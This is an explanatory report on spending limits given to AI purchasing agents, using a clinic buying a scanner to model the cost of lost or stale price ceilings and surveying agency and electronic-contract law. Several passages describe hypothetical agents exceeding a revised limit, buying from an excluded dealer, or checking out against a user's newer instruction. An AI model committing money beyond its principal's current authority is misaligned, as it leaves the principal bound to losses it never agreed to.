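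Reservations also help when it is unclear whether a purchase went through. If the dealer's website stops responding just after the agent places an order, an agent that tries again could buy a second scanner. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends counting the item as possibly bought until the system finds out. The clinic might miss a good offer from another dealer in the meantime, but that costs less than buying a spare scanner.

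### When the limit changes after the agent last looked

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent exceeds a limit that was not lost in a handoff. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Technical problems stretch the negotiation over several days, and partway through, the principal realises that the figure should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong, so the company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

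The same could happen to the clinic if the leasing company cut its rate and the ceiling fell to $17,440. An agent whose brief still listed $18,400 might sign at $18,000, which is $560 over the new ceiling, and the $20,000 payment cap wouldn't stop it. The brief was right when the orchestrator wrote it, so checking it against the manager's original words wouldn't reveal the problem.

An agent's old permissions can also remain valid after a user gives new instructions. Luitel gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent still has a valid checkout permission from weeks earlier, so the shop accepts its order.

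The most direct remedy is to check the current limit immediately before committing. Reid and colleagues suggest that the buyer's agent ask for confirmation at that point, and the protocol in *Provable Authority* checks the policy again just before a payment goes out. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period before a deal takes effect, which gives the principal time to cancel. The marketplace or the seller must agree to a cooling-off period, whereas the clinic can arrange a final check by itself.

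A final check partly conflicts with Schelling's advice, because a limit that nobody can change during the negotiation is the most likely to go out of date. One compromise is to let the recorded ceiling fall during the talks but not rise. The agent could then truthfully tell the dealer that nobody will raise its limit this week, and it would still learn of a cut from $18,400 to $17,440. But the ceiling couldn't rise if a dealer improved the package.

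## What a lost limit costs the principal

Suppose the bargaining agent receives neither of the clinic's price limits and buys a scanner for $19,200 plus $1,900 of extras, a total of $21,100. The clinic has paid $800 more than its walk-away price for the scanner and $1,100 more than its budget for the whole purchase.

The clinic would have been $800 better off with the lease. This loss is easy to overlook because four years of lease payments also come to $19,200 before the adjustments for servicing and resale.

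Exceeding the walk-away price by $800 costs the clinic $800, but going $1,100 over budget can cost far less or far more than $1,100, depending on where the extra money comes from. If the clinic can borrow it for three months at 8 per cent a year, the excess costs $22 in interest. If the account is empty and the payment fails after the dealer has shipped the scanner, the clinic may owe the dealer's costs and still have no scanner.

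The two figures overlap, so adding them to get $1,900 overstates the harm. But fixing one problem wouldn't necessarily fix the other. If the agent had paid only $18,400 for the scanner, the purchase would still have been $300 over budget.

### The average cost of a wrong ceiling

An agent with the wrong ceiling often still makes a good deal, so a single purchase is weak evidence of what lost limits cost over time. A simple model gives the average cost.

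In this example, the buyer's true walk-away price is 100, so compared with walking away, the buyer gains 5 by buying at 95 and loses 5 by buying at 105. The buyer doesn't know the seller's minimum price, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 120. The agent makes a deal whenever the seller's minimum is no higher than the limit in the agent's brief.

Assume first that the agent is a very good haggler and always pays exactly the seller's minimum. The limit then only tells it when to stop. With the right limit of 100, it reaches a deal with two thirds of sellers. Their minimums average 80, so the average gain per deal is 20, and the expected gain per negotiation is

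2/3 × 20 = 13.33.

If the brief sets a limit of 110, the agent makes a deal with five sellers in six at an average price of 85, for an expected gain of 5/6 × 15 = 12.5. With a limit of 90, it makes a deal with half the sellers at an average price of 75, and the expected gain is again 1/2 × 25 = 12.5. Without a limit, it buys from every seller at an average price of 90, and the expected gain is 10.

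Now assume that the price ends up midway between the seller's minimum and the limit in the brief. With the right limit, the average price in a deal is 90, and the expected gain is 2/3 × 10 = 6.67. With a limit of 110, the average price rises to 97.5 and the expected gain falls to 5/6 × 2.5 = 2.08. With a limit of 90, the average price is 82.5 and the expected gain is 1/2 × 17.5 = 8.75. An agent with no limit behaves as if its limit were 120, the highest minimum any seller has. It pays 105 on average, so the principal loses 5 per negotiation and would do better not to negotiate.

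Real agents probably fall between these cases. In the bargaining test that restated the reservation price every round, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 70 per cent of the available gain, which corresponds to a price 30 per cent of the way from the seller's minimum to the buyer's limit. The middle column below uses that share.

| Limit in the brief | Negotiations that end in a deal | Gain if the agent pays the seller's minimum | Gain if the price is 30% of the way to the limit | Gain if the price is midway |
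|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 12.50 | 10.25 | 8.75 |
| 100 (correct) | 67% | 13.33 | 9.33 | 6.67 |
| 110 | 83% | 12.50 | 6.25 | 2.08 |
| None (120) | 100% | 10.00 | 1.00 | −5.00 |

### Why small errors can be cheap or expensive

When the agent pays the seller's minimum, a small error in the limit affects only deals priced near 100, where the buyer has little to gain or lose. The buyer loses 2 by wrongly refusing a price of 98 or wrongly accepting one of 102. An error of e points has an expected cost of e²/120, which is about 0.03 for an error of 2 and 0.83 for an error of 10.

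When the price depends on the limit, the error affects every deal. Raising the limit by one point raises the price of each deal by half a point. The agent makes a deal in two thirds of negotiations, so the first point of error costs the principal about a third of a point per negotiation on average.

With a limit of 110, the buyer's expected gain falls by 4.58. Of this, 3.33 comes from deals that the agent would have made anyway but now makes at a price 5 points higher, and 1.25 comes from deals with sellers whose minimum is above 100. In half of all negotiations, the agent overpays by 5 but the price is still below the true walk-away price, so an auditor who compares these contracts with the manager's ceiling would find nothing wrong.

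For the clinic, one point is $184. If the orchestrator gives the $20,000 total as the ceiling for the scanner alone, the limit is 8.7 points too high. The expected cost is then $116 if the agent always gets the seller's minimum and $707 if the price ends up midway. If the brief omits the ceiling, these expected costs rise to $613 and $2,147.

These sums help to decide how much checking is worthwhile. If 2 per cent of briefs omit the ceiling, the error rate assumed earlier for each limit, the average loss is between $12 and $43 per scanner. A clinic buying one scanner might not need an elaborate check, but a firm buying a thousand similar machines could lose up to $43,000 on average.

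The range of seller minimums is assumed, and it is wide for a clinic that has already looked at dealers' prices. If sellers' minimums were clustered near 100, the same error would change more deals. The model also includes only price and assumes the clinic loses nothing by walking away. After three weeks of haggling, a clinic may no longer be able to get the lease on the same terms.

### Why a stricter limit can pay

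In the midway case, the buyer does better with a limit of 90 than with its true limit. It loses deals with sellers whose minimum is between 90 and 100, but those deals were worth only 2.5 on average, and it saves 5 on every other deal. The best limit is 86.7, which gives an expected gain of 8.89. More generally, if the price ends up a share s of the way from the seller's minimum to the limit, the best limit is

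60 + 40/(1 + s).

This equals 100 when s is zero, so a stricter limit helps only if the buyer's limit influences the price. A shop with fixed prices will charge the same whatever limit the brief sets, and a buyer with a stricter limit will miss good purchases.

By the same calculation, rounding the clinic's $18,400 down to $18,000 would cost it $7 on average in the first case and gain it $122 in the midway case. Even with that possible gain, rounding would still require the manager's consent.

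Margins can also accumulate. Suppose the manager cautiously states a ceiling of 90, the orchestrator takes off another 10 per cent, and the bargaining agent keeps 10 per cent in reserve. The working limit is then 72.9. The agent makes a deal in only about one negotiation in five, and the expected gain in the midway case is 6.52, slightly less than if everyone had used the true limit. Each adjustment was sensible, but nobody knew about the others, so a brief should state whether its limit already includes a margin.

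A more serious objection is that the seller can do the same thing. Suppose the seller's agent has instructions to treat its minimum as 10 points higher than it is, and the price ends up midway between the two limits in the briefs:

| Limits in the two briefs | Negotiations that end in a deal | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 67% | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Buyer's stricter by 10 | 50% | 8.75 | 3.75 |
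| Seller's stricter by 10 | 50% | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| Both stricter by 10 | 33% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The buyer gains more by using the stricter limit, whichever limit the seller uses, and the same is true for the seller. If both use the stricter limit, each gains 5.00 instead of 6.67, and half of the worthwhile deals fail.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses this situation with a buyer and a seller who each submit a sealed offer. In equilibrium, each side's offer rises with its own reservation price and also depends on its estimate of the other's. An orchestrator therefore cannot safely apply one fixed discount to every ceiling. It needs some idea of what dealers will accept and whether they are also asking for more than their minimum, and the clinic may know neither.

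### What round numbers cost on eBay

The model covers the cost of giving the agent a wrong limit. Rounding can have another cost if the other side sees the number, and there is good field evidence of this from bargaining between people.

Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied 10.5 million eBay listings of collectibles with asking prices from $50 to $550. Buyers could pay the asking price or make an offer. Sellers who asked for an exact multiple of $100 received offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than sellers who asked for a nearby precise amount. An item listed at $500 sold for about $31 to $36 less than nearby prices would predict.

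In return, sellers who listed at round prices received a first offer 6 to 11 days sooner, compared with an average wait of 28 days. Their items were also 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to sell within 60 days, when only about a fifth of all items sold. Backus and colleagues conclude that a round price signals that the seller will take less for a quick sale.

Sellers' later behaviour supports this. Sellers with round prices were more likely to accept a given offer, and their counter-offers were lower. The most experienced sellers still used round prices, though less often than beginners, and their round prices drew even larger discounts. This makes it less likely that round prices are just a beginner's mistake.

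Items with round prices might be worse in ways visible to buyers but not to the researchers. To test this, the researchers used listings from British sellers that also appeared on eBay's American site. British buyers saw a round price such as £200, whereas Americans saw search results with the price converted into an uneven number of dollars. For the same goods, round prices lowered British buyers' offers more than Americans' offers. The difference was about £2 at £100 and £15 to £19 at £500. Americans could still see the price in pounds after opening a listing, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

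Buyers on eBay treated round prices as more open to negotiation than precise ones, whereas Krifka's example of the car seller suggested that people take a round price in a negotiation at face value. The effect can be much smaller elsewhere. Homes in Illinois listed at multiples of $50,000 sold for about 0.15 per cent less, or roughly $600, and the difference was statistically significant only in comparisons of homes listed by the same estate agent.

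The evidence applies most directly to an agent that sells. If the clinic wants to list an old monitor at $413 and the orchestrator rounds this to $400, the clinic asks for $13 less, and buyers may also make lower offers because the price is round. A seller may accept a lower price for a quick sale, but the clinic never chose to. Listing the monitor at $399.99 wouldn't help, because on eBay, prices just below a multiple of $100 had about the same effect as the multiple itself.

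A buyer's limit is normally secret, so rounding it in the brief sends the seller no signal. But the seller sees the agent's offers, and an agent whose brief contains only round figures may be more inclined to make round offers. When eBay buyers opened with a round offer, sellers conceded less in their counter-offers, apparently because they thought the buyer was willing to pay more. By that pattern, the clinic's agent would do better to open at $16,350 than at $16,000 or $16,500, if it can afford the difference.

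The traders on eBay were mostly people, and nobody knows whether AI sellers draw the same conclusion from a round offer. The language models that took round prices literally in Tsvilodub and colleagues' test might not draw it.

### Limits that cost everything at once

When an agent breaks a price ceiling, the loss usually grows with the size of the breach, but an exclusion is either kept or broken, so any breach causes the full loss.

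Suppose the clinic is in a legal dispute with the excluded dealer, and buying from that dealer would weaken its case by an amount worth $15,000. The dealer offers a scanner for $16,400, which is $2,000 below the walk-away price. An agent that has lost the exclusion will see this as the best offer on the market. If it buys, the clinic ends up $13,000 worse off than with the lease, or $12,500 worse off if the agent negotiates another $500 off.

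The expected cost depends on how often the agent loses the exclusion and how often the excluded dealer then makes the best offer. If orchestrators omit the exclusion from 2 per cent of briefs and the dealer would win a quarter of searches, the agent makes the forbidden purchase once in 200 searches. The average cost is $65 per search, but one clinic in 200 loses $13,000 and the others lose nothing.

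A quarter may also be too low, because principals often exclude dealers for faults that lower their prices, such as poor repairs or missing paperwork. An agent that compares only price and stated terms would then choose the excluded dealer more often than by chance.

A deadline can work the same way. Suppose the clinic has a contract worth $6,000 to screen an employer's staff from 15 March, and the employer can cancel if the scanner isn't working by then. Being one day late costs as much as being ten days late. If the brief gives the deadline as "mid-March" and there is a one-in-five chance that the agent agrees to an installation on the 15th or 16th, the expected cost is $1,200, which is more than the $800 the clinic lost by overpaying for the scanner.

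Making a limit too strict does less harm. If the brief gives the deadline as 12 March instead of 14 March, it rules out only the dealers who would finish on the 13th or 14th, which matters little when there are several dealers. The clinic gains nothing from having the scanner early, but the two-day margin protects it if installation takes a day longer than the dealer promised.

With some deadlines, the loss grows gradually. If each late day means cancelled appointments worth $300, six days cost $1,800, and a dealer could reasonably offer a discount to cover the delay. The agent can only judge such an offer if the brief explains what happens after the deadline. "Working by 14 March, or we lose a $6,000 contract" and "working by 14 March, and each day after that costs us $300" give the same date but should lead to different decisions.

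A brief can also cost the principal money by overstating the urgency. In the supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the prompt stated how much each side's gains shrank with each extra round of bargaining. The experiment's design could explain some of the variation in how the agents divided the gains, and these patience settings accounted for 90 per cent of that explained variation. The researchers point out that a firm can set the patience in its agent's prompt separately from its actual cost of delay.

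An orchestrator that condenses "working by 14 March" into "urgent" may make that choice without meaning to. The agent could meet the date and still pay more than necessary. But both sides in the experiment knew each other's patience, so the effect may be weaker when a dealer has to guess the agent's.

### When an overpriced deal binds the principal

If the clinic's agent is a person and signs at $19,200, who bears the $800 depends on what authority the agent had. American courts often look to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarizes the rules.

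Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes actual from apparent authority by whose belief matters. An agent has *actual authority* to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. An agent has *apparent authority* if the other party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

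Suppose the clinic employs a human buyer, tells her privately to pay at most $18,400, and introduces her to dealers as its purchasing manager. If she signs at $19,200, she exceeds her actual authority. But the dealer doesn't know about the limit, and purchasing managers commonly agree to such prices, so the contract probably binds the clinic and the dealer keeps the extra $800. The clinic's complaint is against the buyer, who had a duty to follow its lawful instructions.

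A secret limit therefore protects the clinic much better against its buyer than against the dealer. Even if the buyer never mentions that she is acting for the clinic, the clinic can't rely on private instructions that give her less authority than a dealer who knew about the clinic would reasonably have assumed she had.

The dealer's belief must still rest on the principal's conduct. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for US federal courts, makes clear that an agent can't create apparent authority by her own acts alone. If a stranger claims to buy for the clinic and the clinic has done nothing to support the claim, the clinic isn't bound.

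The rules also mean that revealing the ceiling could help the clinic in a dispute, although it usually hurts in bargaining. A dealer that has read "I can't go above $18,400 without my manager" will have trouble arguing that it reasonably believed the buyer could sign at $19,200.

Similar rules apply when an agent delegates to a second person. If the clinic hires a purchasing firm and the firm appoints a negotiator, the negotiator is a *subagent*, and the firm is responsible to the clinic for what the negotiator does. If the firm gives the negotiator the wrong ceiling, the clinic can claim the $800 from the firm.

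### When the agent is software

The resemblance to an orchestrator and its bargaining agent ends at that claim, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and software has no money to compensate anyone. A clinic that runs both agents itself can't recover the $800 from either, though it might have a claim against the software supplier, depending on their contract. If the clinic instead hires a purchasing firm that uses AI, the firm can still be held responsible for the mistake.

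The clinic also cannot escape the deal just because no person saw it. Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the version in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. Under the version in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction*, the law that would otherwise apply determines the contract's terms. Ordinary contract law then has to deal with any mistake in the contract.

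The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) goes further in a model law it adopted in 2024 as a template for national legislation. The accompanying guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system "bears the risk of the output of that system" (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the system's actions count as those of the person who uses it to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected. Who that person is depends on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the clinic's scanner, that would almost certainly be the clinic, even if another company runs the software.

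This may leave the clinic worse off than if it had used a human buyer. A human buyer who says "I'm authorised to go to $20,000" doesn't gain that authority by saying so, but if an AI agent sends the same sentence, the dealer can argue that it is the clinic's own message. The model law leaves the law of agency in place and doesn't decide who is liable, so this argument wouldn't settle the case, but it would give the dealer a strong starting point.

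### Mistakes the dealer should have noticed

The model law includes an exception that countries can choose to adopt. The dealer can't rely on the agent's action if the clinic could not reasonably have expected it and the dealer knew, or should have known, that the clinic didn't expect it.

If the agent misplaces a decimal point and agrees to pay $192,000, the clinic could probably refuse to pay. No clinic would expect that price, and any dealer in refurbished scanners would realise that something had gone wrong. The clinic is much less likely to be able to refuse a price of $19,200, because it is plausible for the scanner and the dealer has no reason to suspect that the clinic would rather lease.

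The clinic could also have trouble meeting the first condition. During the drafting, delegates described unexpected actions as ones that lead to a contract the party wouldn't have made, or would have made only on fundamentally different terms. The clinic wouldn't have bought at $19,200, which helps its case. But the test is what the clinic could reasonably have expected from its system, and information about how the system works can count. As it becomes better known that agents lose limits when they brief one another, it will be harder to claim that a lost limit was unexpected.

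The exception therefore covers large errors better than the small ones handoffs are likely to produce. When a lost ceiling leads to a believable price, the principal bears the loss and is also the least likely to notice it.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes a more forgiving view from the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. Under that rule, a clinic whose orchestrator wrote "some flexibility up to $20,000" might be able to avoid the contract.

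The clinic's manager gave exact instructions, but they became vague when one of the clinic's own programs passed them to another. If that were enough to cancel a deal, a buyer could benefit from careless briefing by keeping the good purchases and canceling the bad ones. Dealers would then ask for a human signature or refuse to deal with AI agents.

If the clinic excluded a supplier because the law forbids buying from it, the model law does not excuse a purchase from that supplier merely because software made it. The clinic could then face a penalty and also be left with a scanner it did not want.

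### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

The clinic can improve its position before the bargaining starts. UNCITRAL's model law lets the parties agree on whom an automated system's actions are attributed to and what happens after an unexpected one, and trading platforms already have rules for reversing erroneous trades. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms that firms could use for this purpose. The European Law Institute hasn't yet approved the May 2026 text.

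A simpler step is a notice from the clinic itself, sent to every dealer before its agent makes an offer:

> Our purchasing agent can negotiate but cannot conclude a contract. No purchase is binding until the clinic's manager confirms it in writing.

A dealer who has read this notice can't easily claim to have believed that the agent had the final say. The notice contains no figure, so it reveals neither the $18,400 ceiling nor the $20,000 budget. The clinic also has to follow it in practice. If the manager routinely lets the agent's orders through without confirming them, a dealer could reasonably conclude that the clinic no longer requires confirmation.
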